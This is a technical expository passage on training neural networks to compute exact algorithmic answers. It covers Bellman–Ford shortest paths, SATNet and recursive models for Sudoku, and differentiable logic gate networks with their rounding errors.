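The shortest-path problem is to find the route of least total length from a source node to a target node in a graph whose edges have non-negative lengths. Unlike with vertex cover and Max-Cut, relaxing the problem to a linear program (LP) does not change the optimal value. Fast exact algorithms have existed since the 1950s, so nobody needs a network to solve it. The problem is useful for research because a small network can implement one of these algorithms exactly, so if a network with a suitable architecture fails after training, the cause is its training.

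### Why the LP has a whole-number solution

Each direction of each edge has a variable that is 1 if the route uses it and 0 otherwise. One unit of flow leaves the source, one unit arrives at the target, and inflow equals outflow at every other node. The relaxation allows any non-negative values, so the unit of flow can split between routes.

Splitting the flow between routes never gives a lower average length than sending it all along the shortest one. If 30% of the flow takes a route of length 10 and 70% takes one of length 12, the average length is 11.4, and sending everything along the shorter route gives 10. Every fractional solution is a mixture of routes like this one, perhaps with loops that cannot reduce the average. At least one route in the mixture is no longer than the average, so a single route always attains the LP's best value.

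The general reason is a property called total unimodularity. If an LP of this kind has an optimum, some corner of the feasible region attains it, and a corner is the solution of a system of linear equations taken from the constraints. Each value in that solution is a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the system's coefficients. A matrix is totally unimodular if every square block formed by choosing any of its rows and columns has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The denominators are then 1 or −1, so whole numbers on the right-hand side of the constraints give whole numbers at every corner. The shortest-path constraints have this property because each edge variable appears in exactly two of the flow equations, once with coefficient 1 and once with −1. The three vertex cover constraints on a triangle have determinant 2, which is why that LP's solution contained halves.

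A tight LP also gives a complete certificate. If every node has a number, with 0 at the source, and following an edge never raises the number by more than the edge's length, then the target's number is a lower bound on the length of every route. The true distances satisfy this rule and make the bound equal to the length of the best route, so anyone can use them to check that a proposed route is optimal.

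### Bellman–Ford in ReLU units

The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate d_v of each node's distance from the source. The source starts at 0 and every other node starts at a very large number. In each round, every node compares its own estimate with the routes through its neighbours and keeps the smallest:

d_v ← min(d_v, d_u + w_uv for every neighbour u)

Here w_uv is the length of the edge between u and v. After k rounds, the estimate is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges, so n − 1 rounds are enough for n nodes. Each round is a message-passing step in which each node takes the minimum of the messages it receives.

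A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), and one such unit is enough to compare two numbers:

min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)

If a is 7 and b is 10, the unit outputs 3 and the result is 7. If a is 12 and b is 10, the unit outputs 0 and the result is 10. Repeating this for each neighbour gives the whole Bellman–Ford step. The formula is exact for all real numbers and uses only the weights 1 and −1.

Training usually produces weights that are only close to these values. Suppose every round multiplies its result by 1.01. On a route of 100 edges, the first edge's length goes through 100 rounds and grows by a factor of 1.01^100, about 2.7. Later edges go through fewer rounds. If every edge has length 1, the network outputs a distance of 172 instead of 100. With a factor of 0.99, even a correct estimate keeps shrinking, because each node's old estimate is one of the candidates for the minimum. The estimate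 falls by at least 1% in every further round, and after 100 of them it is at most 37% of the true distance.

If all the edge lengths are whole numbers, rounding the distances after each round can stop errors from accumulating. But rounding only removes errors smaller than one half, and a 1% error reaches that size at a distance of 50. At larger distances, a single round can produce an error that rounding does not remove.

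### Distances and routes

Shortest distances change gradually as edge lengths change, but the best route can switch abruptly. Suppose the two best routes to a node have lengths 10.00 and 10.01. Adding 0.02 to an edge used only by the first route raises the distance from 10.00 to 10.01, but the best route is now the second one, which may run through a different part of the graph.

A network with an error of 0.1% could therefore output an accurate distance and still select the wrong route. That route would be only 0.01 longer, which hardly matters to a driver, but a network meant to find the shortest route would not be exact. If the lengths are whole numbers and the errors are below one half, an ordinary program can round the distances and trace a shortest route back from the target. When routes tie, a task that accepts only one answer must also specify a tie-breaking rule.

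### Small training sets and graphs of any size

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a message-passing network's training loss on a few small graphs is low enough, the network carries out K rounds of Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size. The network takes minimums by design, but the small ReLU networks before and after each minimum could compute many functions other than the right one. Nearly all the training graphs are paths with at most K + 1 edges. The loss is the average error in the distances, plus a penalty η for every nonzero network weight.

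The proof relies on this penalty. If the network has L layers and each of its small ReLU networks has m layers, then K rounds of Bellman–Ford need mL + mK + K non-zero weights. For K = L = m = 2, that is 10. Nerem and colleagues show that a network with fewer non-zero weights cannot fit the training graphs well, so the lowest possible loss is η times this number. A network whose loss is within ε of this minimum, with ε smaller than η, cannot have any extra non-zero weights. Such a network reduces to a short chain of minimums, additions and multiplications, and the training examples force the multipliers close to their correct values.

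With the resulting error bound, every output is between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct K-round distance, where M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that can be reached from their sources. The error is purely relative because the network has no non-zero weight left to add a constant. The bound holds for every graph whose total edge length is below the large number that stands for "not yet reached".

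For whole-number lengths, rounding gives the exact distance as long as Mε times the distance is less than one half. If Mε is 0.004, this covers distances up to 124. The guarantee for graphs of any size is therefore for approximate distances, and it becomes exact for all distances only if the loss is exactly at its minimum.

The number of non-zero weights has no useful gradient, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (the ℓ1 penalty). They trained a network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and tested it on 200 graphs, including complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The relative test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also ran the trained networks three times in a row, to compute six rounds, on random graphs with 1,000 nodes. The error was about 0.4% with the penalty and 9.5% without it, although the unpenalised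 network's error was only 1.8% after a single run.

*MINAR* (2026), which looks for the part of a trained network that performs a given task, recovered the Bellman–Ford circuit from a network of this type. It also found that a network trained on both Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search together had learned a shortcut for the search based on shortest-path distances.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, reduce the training set to K + 1 paths. Each path has a single non-zero length, which is on a different edge each time except in one path, where it is at the starting node. Their penalty is a version of ℓ1 whose strength varies by layer, so gradient descent can minimise the same loss that the theorem uses. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, where ε is at most one half, the error at a node with K-round distance x is at most ε(x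 + 1). With ε = 0.01 and whole-number lengths, rounding always gives the exact answer for distances up to 48.

The theorem's conditions are severe. For two rounds and two-layer ReLU networks, they require a penalty strength of about 2 billion and a training edge about 90 billion long. The minimum loss is then about 39 billion, and the network's loss must be within 0.5 of that minimum. Wittig and colleagues outline ways around these requirements, and they used a penalty strength of 0.1 in their experiments. On test graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes, the error stayed at about 0.0033, compared with 0.005 to 0.006 for the ordinary ℓ1 penalty.

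Their more general theorem covers other algorithms. It applies when every possible input is close to one of a finite set of training examples, using a measure of distance under which neither the target nor the network changes too quickly. A low training loss, with a penalty that limits how quickly the network can change, then guarantees a small error on every input. The theorem covers a truncated form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, and the knapsack problem with a bounded number of items, because it can be rewritten as finding a shortest path in a larger graph.

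### What message passing cannot learn

Wittig and colleagues also prove that a standard message-passing network cannot approximate shortest-path distances if the source node is unmarked. In their experiments, networks without the mark had test errors between 0.82 and 0.99.

These networks also cannot compute the total length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the nodes. Consider two graphs that each have six nodes and an edge between every pair. In the first, the edges of length 1 form a six-node ring, and in the second they form two separate triangles. All other edges have length 2. The minimum spanning tree has total length 5 in the first graph and 6 in the second. Every node in both graphs has two edges of length 1 and three of length 2, so identical starting features lead to identical states, as they did for Max-Cut. Marking one node distinguishes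 these two graphs, but Wittig and colleagues prove that it is not enough for all graphs. A stronger network that marks each node in turn and combines the results can approximate the total length.

Counting a node's neighbours is an intermediate case. A network that sums its messages can represent the count exactly. But the general learning theorem does not apply if the number of neighbours is unlimited, because any finite training set leaves out graphs with much larger counts. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the network learns the count, though the count may still be learnable.

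Neither the theorem by Nerem and colleagues nor those by Wittig and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss. The earlier theorem by Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues covers training, but only for infinitely wide networks that learn the algorithm's instructions directly. The training set grows with the square of the largest number of edges at a node.

### Networks with discrete internal states

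Neural algorithmic reasoning is the study of training networks to carry out the steps of classical algorithms. The networks usually store intermediate results as vectors of real numbers, which can drift on inputs unlike the training examples. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) avoid this drift by restricting each node and edge to a small set of discrete states.

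Edge lengths and distances remain real numbers, but the network can use them only in limited ways. When a node selects a neighbour to receive a message from, it can take into account which candidate has the smallest number. The node's discrete state then determines whether to keep a number, add 1 to it or pass it along an edge to be added to another number. These switches are either 0 or 1, so the network cannot multiply a number by 1.01, for example. During training, the choices are soft and gradually sharpen, and the finished network uses argmax.

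Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on graphs with at most 16 nodes. The table compares its results on shortest paths with those of an earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network. A graph counts as correct only if the answer at every node is correct.

| Nodes in the test graph | Pointer Graph Network, correct nodes | Pointer Graph Network, correct graphs | Discrete network, correct graphs |
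|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 80 | 94.2% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 160 | 92.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |

The discrete network also scored 100% on the other five tasks, which included breadth-first and depth-first search. Without the discrete states, it did no better than the earlier designs.

The discrete states also make a proof possible. Each node receives exactly one message, and its next state depends only on that message and its current state. There are finitely many combinations, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked them all, along with the rule for choosing a neighbour. Every combination matched the original algorithm, which shows that the trained network is correct on graphs of any size. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion similarly proved in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026) that discrete controllers extracted from trained networks carry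 out arithmetic exactly.

This success depended on training data that showed the correct state after every step. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on final answers alone, no network reached a perfect score, even on breadth-first search. A network with k node states tended to use them to count distance from the source, so it failed at distances greater than k. Training with the intermediate states succeeded reliably in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed to.

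### How large an exact network must be

A network that runs Bellman–Ford needs roughly one ReLU unit per edge direction in each round, or about 10 million units for a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges. Some other problems with fast algorithms may need far larger networks, and linear programming theory gives a way to prove this.

*Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) studies networks whose units each output the larger of two weighted sums. Each such unit can be built from three ReLU units. If negative weights appear only on connections from the inputs, the inequalities y ≥ a and y ≥ b can replace each unit y = max(a, b). Minimising the final output then gives the correct value, because raising an intermediate y can never lower that output. A network with s units therefore becomes a linear program (LP) with 2s inequalities. If every LP for a problem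 is large, every network of this restricted type must be large too.

Bellman–Ford fits the restriction if we negate all the lengths, because each round then consists only of additions and maximums. Maximum-weight matching is the task of choosing edges of the greatest total weight so that no two share a node. It has had a polynomial-time algorithm since 1965, but any restricted network for it must be exponentially large. Hertrich and Loho derive this from Thomas Rothvoß's proof that any LP for the problem needs exponentially many inequalities.

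These bounds apply to networks that take real-valued weights as inputs. If the inputs are bits, ReLU units can implement logic gates, so networks of polynomial size can solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. But changing one bit can completely change such a network's output, and the construction does not work for real-valued inputs.

Ordinary networks can also subtract intermediate results. Hertrich and Loho show that any such network equals the difference of two restricted ones, so its output is the value of one LP minus the value of another. *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtraction can reduce the required size exponentially. Its example is based on the minimum-weight cut that separates an odd-sized group of nodes from the rest of a graph with an even number n of nodes. Any single LP for this problem has exponential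 size, but a ReLU network needs at most a constant times n^8 units. The network finds the minimum-weight cut between every pair of nodes, sorts the results using the exact minimum formula, and combines them by addition and subtraction.

Black and colleagues also prove that even networks that can subtract need exponential size for almost all matroids, the structures on which a greedy algorithm always finds the heaviest solution. The proof relies on there being far more matroids than different problems that small networks could solve, so it doesn't identify a particular matroid that needs a large network. Most matroids also have no short description, so the greedy algorithm is fast only if it can look up which sets of elements are allowed.

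For maximum-weight perfect matching in bipartite graphs, the constraint matrix is totally unimodular and the LP is small. Even so, Black and colleagues list as an open question whether a polynomial-size ReLU network can compute the maximum weight exactly.

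## Sudoku: learning the rules through a relaxation

A Sudoku is a 9 by 9 grid, divided into nine 3 by 3 boxes, with some digits already in place. The task is to fill the empty cells so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A program given these rules can solve the puzzles easily. The task is harder for a network trained only on puzzles and their solutions, because it has to learn the constraints as well as satisfy them. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) puts a semidefinite relaxation, like the one for Max-Cut, inside a neural network and trains the relaxation's constraints.

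### A solver as a layer

SATNet relaxes maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), a version of Max-3-SAT in which each clause (an "or") can contain any number of variables. Sudoku needs 729 variables, one for each digit in each cell. A matrix S has a row for each clause and a column for each variable. Normally an entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the negation and 0 if it contains neither. In SATNet, the entries are real-valued weights that training adjusts.

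As in Max-Cut, each variable becomes a unit vector. One extra unit vector, v_⊤, marks the direction that means "true", and S has a column for it too. The layer looks for the vectors that minimise

the sum, over the rows of S, of |s_⊤v_⊤ + s_1v_1 + … + s_nv_n|²

where the s values are that row's entries. The forward pass begins with the known variables. A true variable gets the vector v_⊤, a false one gets −v_⊤, and an input that is only probably true gets a vector in between. The solver then goes through the unknown variables in turn, pointing each vector directly away from a weighted sum of the others, until the vectors stop moving. The angle θ between a vector and v_⊤ gives the probability that the variable is true, which is 1 − θ/180°, as in the Goemans–Williamson rounding. At test time, the program can round with random hyperplanes or simply apply a threshold.

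Training requires computing how the solution changes with the weights. The program can do this by differentiating equations that the solution satisfies, without tracing back through the solver's steps. For example, suppose a layer outputs the x that minimises x² − wx. At the minimum, 2x − w = 0, so raising w by a small amount raises x by half as much, however the solver found x. At SATNet's solution, every unknown vector points directly away from its weighted sum. Differentiating the equations for this condition gives a linear system, which a second round of coordinate updates solves. A linear program would work less well here, because its solution usually stays at the same corner when the weights change slightly, so the gradient is zero.

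OptNet, an earlier layer of this kind, solves quadratic programs. Wang and colleagues found that OptNet and SATNet both learned 4 by 4 Sudoku almost perfectly, but 20 passes through the data took OptNet 12 minutes and SATNet 2 minutes. On 9 by 9 puzzles, OptNet had made little progress after a few days.

### A soft rule beside the true one

A 4 by 4 Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 2 by 2 boxes. Each cell must contain exactly one digit. Writing this rule as clauses takes one clause that requires at least one of the cell's four variables to be true, plus six that each forbid a pair of digits. A single row of S can replace all seven clauses if its entries are −1 for v_⊤ and −½ for each of the four variables. When k of the variables are true, this row's penalty is (k − 1)², which is zero only if k is 1.

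Training is unlikely to produce such tidy numbers, so the last column of the table shows the penalties from an invented row with the entries −0.45, −0.52, −0.50 and −0.55.

| Digits marked true in the cell | True rule | Penalty, ideal row | Penalty, imperfect row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Broken | 1 | 1.04 |
| 1 | Satisfied | 0 | 0.014 |
| 2 | Satisfied | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | Satisfied | 0 | 0.006 |
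| 1 and 2 | Broken | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Broken | 4 | 3.69 |

The imperfect row still separates valid cells from invalid ones by a wide margin. However, it gives a 2 a slightly lower penalty than a 1, although the rules of Sudoku treat all digits the same. This bias is harmless on its own, but a grid's total penalty is the sum over many rows, and their biases could together favour a wrong grid.

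The ideal row also works for the other rules, such as "the top row contains exactly one 3". A 4 by 4 Sudoku needs 64 such rows. A 9 by 9 Sudoku needs 324, and these use −1/7 in place of −½. Wang and colleagues gave SATNet 600 rows and 300 auxiliary variables for working memory, so its weights can represent the rules.

Even perfect weights do not guarantee a correct answer, because the solver works with vectors. The ideal row's penalty is also zero when all four vectors are 120° from v_⊤ and their components perpendicular to v_⊤ sum to zero. Each digit is then true with probability one third. On an empty grid, this arrangement satisfies every relaxed rule but leaves every digit undecided. Clues rule out many such arrangements, but the solved grid may not be the only zero-penalty solution left.

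### Given digits and images of digits

Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles with an average of 36 clues and tested it on 1,000 more, of which it solved 98.3%. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, solved 0.04%, or 15.1% when its input also marked the empty cells. The researchers then shuffled the variables in the same way for every puzzle, which destroys the layout of the grid but preserves the logical relations. SATNet's score did not change, while the convolutional networks solved none of the puzzles.

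In a harder version, the clues were images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network read each image and passed its guesses to SATNet, and the two trained together. This system solved 63.2% of the test puzzles. Wang and colleagues estimated the best achievable score as 74.7%, the chance of reading all of the about 36 clues in a puzzle correctly if the network reads each digit with 99.2% accuracy.

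*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) showed that the image result depended on leaked labels. The training loss compared the whole output grid with the solution, including the clue cells. When the clues are given as digits, those cells are already right and add nothing to the loss. When the clues are images, the output in those cells is the image reader's guess, so the loss trains the image reader with the correct digit for each image. The system therefore learned to read digits from labelled examples before it learned Sudoku. When Chang and colleagues removed the clue cells from the loss, accuracy on image puzzles fell to 0%, while the result for puzzles with digit clues did not change.

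They also found that 8 of 10 training runs failed completely even with the leak. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced this to a bug in the gradient code and to the way the program returned the clue cells. With both corrected, the leaking version solved 66.5% of puzzles.

Topan and colleagues then solved 64.8% of the image puzzles without the leak. Their method first sorts the images into nine groups by appearance, without knowing which digit each group represents. A special loss then matches the groups to digits while SATNet starts to learn the rules, using only the labels for empty cells. The method needs the initial grouping to be at least about 88% accurate, and 4 of 10 grouping runs fell below that.

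They also pointed out that 74.7% is not a strict limit, since a solver might detect that two clues conflict and correct one of them. SATNet can rarely do this. When they changed one clue per board, it recovered the right answer on 3.2% of the boards that still had a solution and on none of the others.

### Whether the weights contain the rules

A score of 98.3% could come from the right rules and an imperfect solver, or from wrong rules that are usually good enough. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, tried to find out which by translating trained weights back into logic. They began with 4 by 4 puzzles, on which SATNet scored 99.89%. Rounding every entry of S to 1, −1 or 0 produced clauses that solved no test puzzles at any threshold they used.

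The layer's output depends on S only through the product C = SᵀS, and many different matrices S have the same C. Rotating S mixes its rows without changing the output, so a single row need not represent a rule.

Writing correct clauses into S does not work well either. When Li and colleagues inserted the true rules of 4 by 4 Sudoku, SATNet solved only 53.95% of the puzzles. The squared penalty represents two-variable clauses faithfully but can distort longer ones. For "exclusive or", which takes four clauses of three variables, all the interactions between variables cancel, so C contains no information about the rule.

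Li and colleagues therefore decoded C instead. Each entry specifies how strongly two variables should be equal or different, and they translated the entries into a weighted MAXSAT problem. An exact solver given this problem solved every 4 by 4 test puzzle, including those that SATNet had got wrong. SATNet had learned adequate rules, and its remaining errors came from solving the problem approximately.

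They also checked the decoded rules on all 85,632 minimal 4 by 4 puzzles, which have a unique solution but would have more than one if any clue were removed. The rules solved every one. This result extends to every 4 by 4 puzzle with a unique solution, because each contains a minimal puzzle and extra correct clues can only eliminate wrong grids. The decoded rules are therefore exact on all such puzzles, although the network they came from is not.

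The same approach did not settle the question for 9 by 9 puzzles. The decoded problem had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and after hours of computation the solvers had neither verified the rules nor found a counterexample. Whenever SATNet gave a wrong answer, the decoded rules scored the true solution higher than that answer, so the error again came from SATNet's solver. But some other wrong grid could still score higher than the true solution.

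SATNet scored only 88.3% in this experiment because Li and colleagues rounded each variable separately. In the original experiments, the program picked one digit per cell and so supplied one of the rules itself. In *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, Lim and Oh (2022) deliberately supplied more knowledge by building the puzzle's symmetries into the weights. This left far fewer weights to learn and substantially improved the results.

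### Recursive networks on harder puzzles

Recent work has mostly dropped the explicit solver and instead uses small networks that revise their answers many times. The usual test is Sudoku-Extreme, which has 422,786 test puzzles. Conventional solvers can complete many of them only by guessing and backtracking. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 has 27 million weights in two networks, one updated more often than the other. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, replaced the two networks with a single one of 5 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and got much better results. Both models trained on 1,000 puzzles and many rearranged copies of them.

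These results depend on repeated computation. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, while an ordinary transformer solved almost none. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that TRM's score on hard puzzles keeps rising when it runs for far more steps than it did in training.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged TRM's two internal states into one, with some parts that change quickly and others that change slowly. Their version, STRM, was more stable than TRM, whose average test accuracy in their runs fell from a peak of 88.3% to 77.3% by the end of training while its training accuracy kept rising. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) generates a pool of candidate answers and learns to choose among them.

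In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover solutions from noisy grids. At test time, the network receives fresh noise in the empty cells at every step, but keeps a memory to which no noise is added. Reusing the same noise at every step cut its score to about 38%, which suggests that the changing noise helps it escape wrong answers. The designers let each cell receive information only from its own row, column and box, so the network did not have to discover which cells constrain each other.

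The most accurate of these systems is the network in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026), which has only 800,000 weights and keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. At each step, it deletes the digits it predicts are impossible, and if the puzzle remains unsolved, it guesses the digit in one cell and continues. When it detects a contradiction, it restarts the puzzle. Like the discrete states used for shortest paths, these lists prevent numerical drift. Deleting a correct digit ruins an attempt, so training penalises this more heavily than keeping a wrong one.

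| System | Test puzzles solved | Solved every one? |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | No |
| TRM | 87.4% | No |
| STRM, with four times the usual number of steps | 96.7% | No |
| Energy-guided model, best version | 2,027 of 2,048 | No |
| Noise-trained network | 99.90% | No |
| Lattice deduction, one network | 99.999% | No |
| Lattice deduction, 15 networks | 100% | Yes |

Nobody has proved that any of these systems is correct beyond the puzzles tested. The group of 15 networks accepts an answer when three of them agree on it. Its perfect score is strong evidence of a low failure rate, but even if the test puzzles were a random sample, a system that failed on seven puzzles in a million would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The search also involves random choices, so a small chance of error always remains, as Davis and colleagues acknowledge.

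A single lattice network gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. In the rest, it either solved the puzzle or returned no answer. This reliability depended partly on knowledge of the game. Davis and colleagues enlarged the set of 1,000 training puzzles by swapping digits and by rotating and reflecting grids, which is valid only because the rules treat all digits alike and have the same symmetries as the grid. Without these extra examples, 3.5% of the answers were wrong. A network trained on 3.8 million different puzzles didn't need the extra examples and solved 99.994% of puzzles.

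Another experiment tested whether such a network learns rules that apply at any size. In "snowflake Sudoku", each puzzle is a cluster of hexagons. The six cells in each hexagon must all differ, and so must the six cells around each point where three hexagons meet. After training on clusters of 4 to 8 hexagons, the network solved every test puzzle in that range. When trained only on clusters of 4 to 6, it solved 77.2% of puzzles with 7 to 10 hexagons and gave wrong answers to 15.8%. The rules are the same at every size, so the network had learned something that worked on small clusters but was not the general rules.

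Anyone who knows the rules can catch such mistakes just by checking the finished grid. SATNet was designed for problems where the rules are unknown, so this check is unavailable.

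## Logic gate networks: training soft gates and rounding them to circuits

SATNet's learned rules were spread across a large matrix of real numbers that nobody could read directly. Logic gate networks avoid this problem because rounding turns their soft mixtures of gates into an ordinary digital circuit, in which each unit applies one Boolean gate to two bits. Every value in the rounded circuit is 0 or 1, so numerical errors can't accumulate. The circuit may still be wrong, either because training found a poor soft network or because rounding changed what a good one computes.

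### A soft version of every gate

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for speed rather than exactness. Its rounded circuits can classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 two-input gates. Training requires soft versions that accept values between 0 and 1. Petersen and colleagues treat the inputs a and b as the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, and the soft gate outputs the probability that the original gate outputs 1. The table gives the formulas for eight gates. The other eight are their negations, and their formulas are 1 minus those shown.

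| Gate | Soft version | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | Always 1 |
| a AND b | ab | NAND |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | (NOT a) OR b |
| Copy a | a | NOT a |
| (NOT a) AND b | b − ab | a OR NOT b |
| Copy b | b | NOT b |
| a XOR b (exclusive or) | a + b − 2ab | XNOR |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | NOR |

When both inputs are 0 or 1, each formula agrees with its gate. The formulas have no trainable parameters, so each unit also has 16 trainable scores, one per gate. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the unit outputs the weighted average of the 16 soft gates. After training, argmax keeps the gate with the largest weight.

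Each unit receives two outputs from the previous layer. These connections are chosen at random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the scores. A particular network therefore cannot represent a function that requires combining two bits its wiring never brings together.

### From one unit to several layers

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. On the input (1, 0), AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the unit outputs 0.4. Rounding keeps only AND, so the output becomes 0.

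| Input | Soft output | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Later layers can enlarge this difference or shrink it. If two such units receive (1, 0) and feed an OR gate, the gate's soft output is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64. An OR gate in the next layer that combines two of these values gives 0.87. In the rounded circuit, all of these values are 0. The soft network's output is then close to 1 while the circuit's is 0, even though every unit after the first layer has all its weight on one gate. With AND gates in the later layers, the soft value would fall from 0.4 to 0.16 and then 0.03, so rounding would barely change the output.

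The assumption of independent inputs adds another error. If both inputs of an XOR gate come from the same unit, the correct output is always 0. But the soft gate still treats them as independent, so when that unit outputs 0.4, the gate outputs 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.48.

Image classifiers can tolerate some of these errors because their answers depend on counts of many output bits. Petersen and colleagues divide the last layer into one group per class and choose the class whose group has the most 1s. With 100 output units per digit, if the winning digit leads by ten, any nine output bits can flip without changing the answer. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, rounding changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%. If a circuit has to produce one particular bit, flipping that bit makes the output wrong.

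Petersen and colleagues also tested their networks on the MONK's problems, three classic benchmarks whose answers follow from logical rules about six attributes. The rounded circuits averaged 100% accuracy on the first problem but only 90.9% on the second, where an ordinary neural network scored 100%. The second problem has only 432 possible inputs, and its rule is that exactly two of the six attributes take their first value.

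### Rounding to the nearest truth table

Choosing the gate with the largest weight (argmax) is not always the best way to round even a single unit. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.4 on AND, 0.3 on "copy a" and 0.3 on OR. Its soft outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. These round to 0, 0, 1 and 1, the truth table of "copy a". Argmax instead picks AND, which outputs 0 rather than 1 for (1, 0).

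This can happen because the 16 weights are redundant. Every soft gate is a combination of the four terms 1, a, b and ab, so many sets of weights produce the same outputs but may round to different gates. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each two-input unit with four numbers, and proves that rounding the unit's output separately for each of the four possible inputs gives the Boolean function closest to the soft one. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) also replaces the 16 weights with four, and reports that training then takes 8.5 times fewer steps. Both methods improve how single units are handled, but neither removes the errors that arise when many units interact.

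### Splitting the loss into three gaps

Gerlach, whose theorem on confident gates was discussed earlier, distinguishes the ways a rounded network can fall short. Suppose the four relevant networks have these average losses (the numbers are invented).

| Network | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible soft network | 0.10 |
| Trained soft network | 0.13 |
| Best possible discrete network of the same shape | 0.15 |
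| Trained network after rounding | 0.20 |

The training gap is the loss of the trained soft network minus that of the best soft network, so it cannot be negative. Here it is 0.03. The relaxation gap is the loss of the best soft network minus that of the best discrete one. It is −0.05 here and is never positive, because every discrete network is also a soft network with all its weight on single gates. The discretization gap is the change in loss from rounding the trained network, here 0.07. It can have either sign, since rounding sometimes improves a badly trained network.

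The three gaps add up to 0.05, the difference between the rounded network and the best discrete one. Gerlach calls this the discrete optimality gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the rounded network is as good as any discrete network of its shape.

Like the integrality gap of a linear program (LP), the relaxation gap compares the best relaxed value with the best discrete value. But the integrality gap is the worst-case ratio of these values over all instances of a problem, whereas the relaxation gap is their difference for one task and one network shape. LPs have no counterpart to the training gap, because a solver finds the relaxed optimum.

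### Why confident gates can still round badly

Gerlach's proof that confident gates can round badly uses a simple task in which the label is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest, independent of the inputs. With squared loss, the best prediction is therefore 0.64 for every input.

The network has N units, and each can become one of two gates, "always 0" or "always 1". The output is 0.064 times the sum of the units' values, so ten units at 1 give exactly 0.64. If every unit puts a weight of 10/N on "always 1" and the rest on "always 0", each unit outputs 10/N and the sum is 10. The soft network therefore also outputs 0.64, and no soft network can have a lower loss.

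With more than 20 units, "always 0" has over half the weight in each unit, so argmax switches every unit off and the circuit outputs 0. The average loss rises from 0.2304 to 0.64, an increase of 0.4096. A discrete network with exactly ten units on would keep the loss at 0.2304, so the discrete optimality gap is also 0.4096.

The gap caused by rounding does not depend on N. With 1,000 units, each has 99% of its weight on "always 0", and with a million units, each has 99.999%. Any continuous measure of uncertainty that is zero for a fully decided unit therefore approaches zero as N grows. Rounding to the nearest truth table would also switch off every unit.

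The argument also holds without noisy labels. Suppose the label is always 1 and the output is one tenth of the sum. With the same weights, the soft network always outputs 1, which is correct, but the rounded circuit always outputs 0.

However, other weights are also optimal. A soft network with ten units fully on and the others fully off has the same loss, and rounding does not change it. The theorem does not show which kind of optimum training reaches. The constant gates in this example are also rare in practice. Petersen and colleagues found very few of them in a trained image classifier, and none in its last layer.

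A better rounding method exists in principle. It fixes one gate at a time, choosing the gate that gives the lowest expected loss when the remaining gates are drawn at random according to their weights. Gerlach shows that the resulting circuit's loss is no higher than the average loss of circuits drawn entirely at random. In the example with 1,000 units, random circuits have an average excess loss of about 0.041, a tenth of the loss from argmax. But computing the expected loss exactly requires averaging over exponentially many circuits.

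Gerlach therefore tried an estimate that takes little compute. It multiplies the change in a unit's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For the gate that argmax would choose, the estimate predicted the real change in loss well, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.99 depending on the layer and network. A unit's uncertainty predicted the change much less well, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.45. The estimate failed when Gerlach used it to look for better gates, because the gates it ranked best changed the output too much for the gradient to be informative.

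### Training with hard choices

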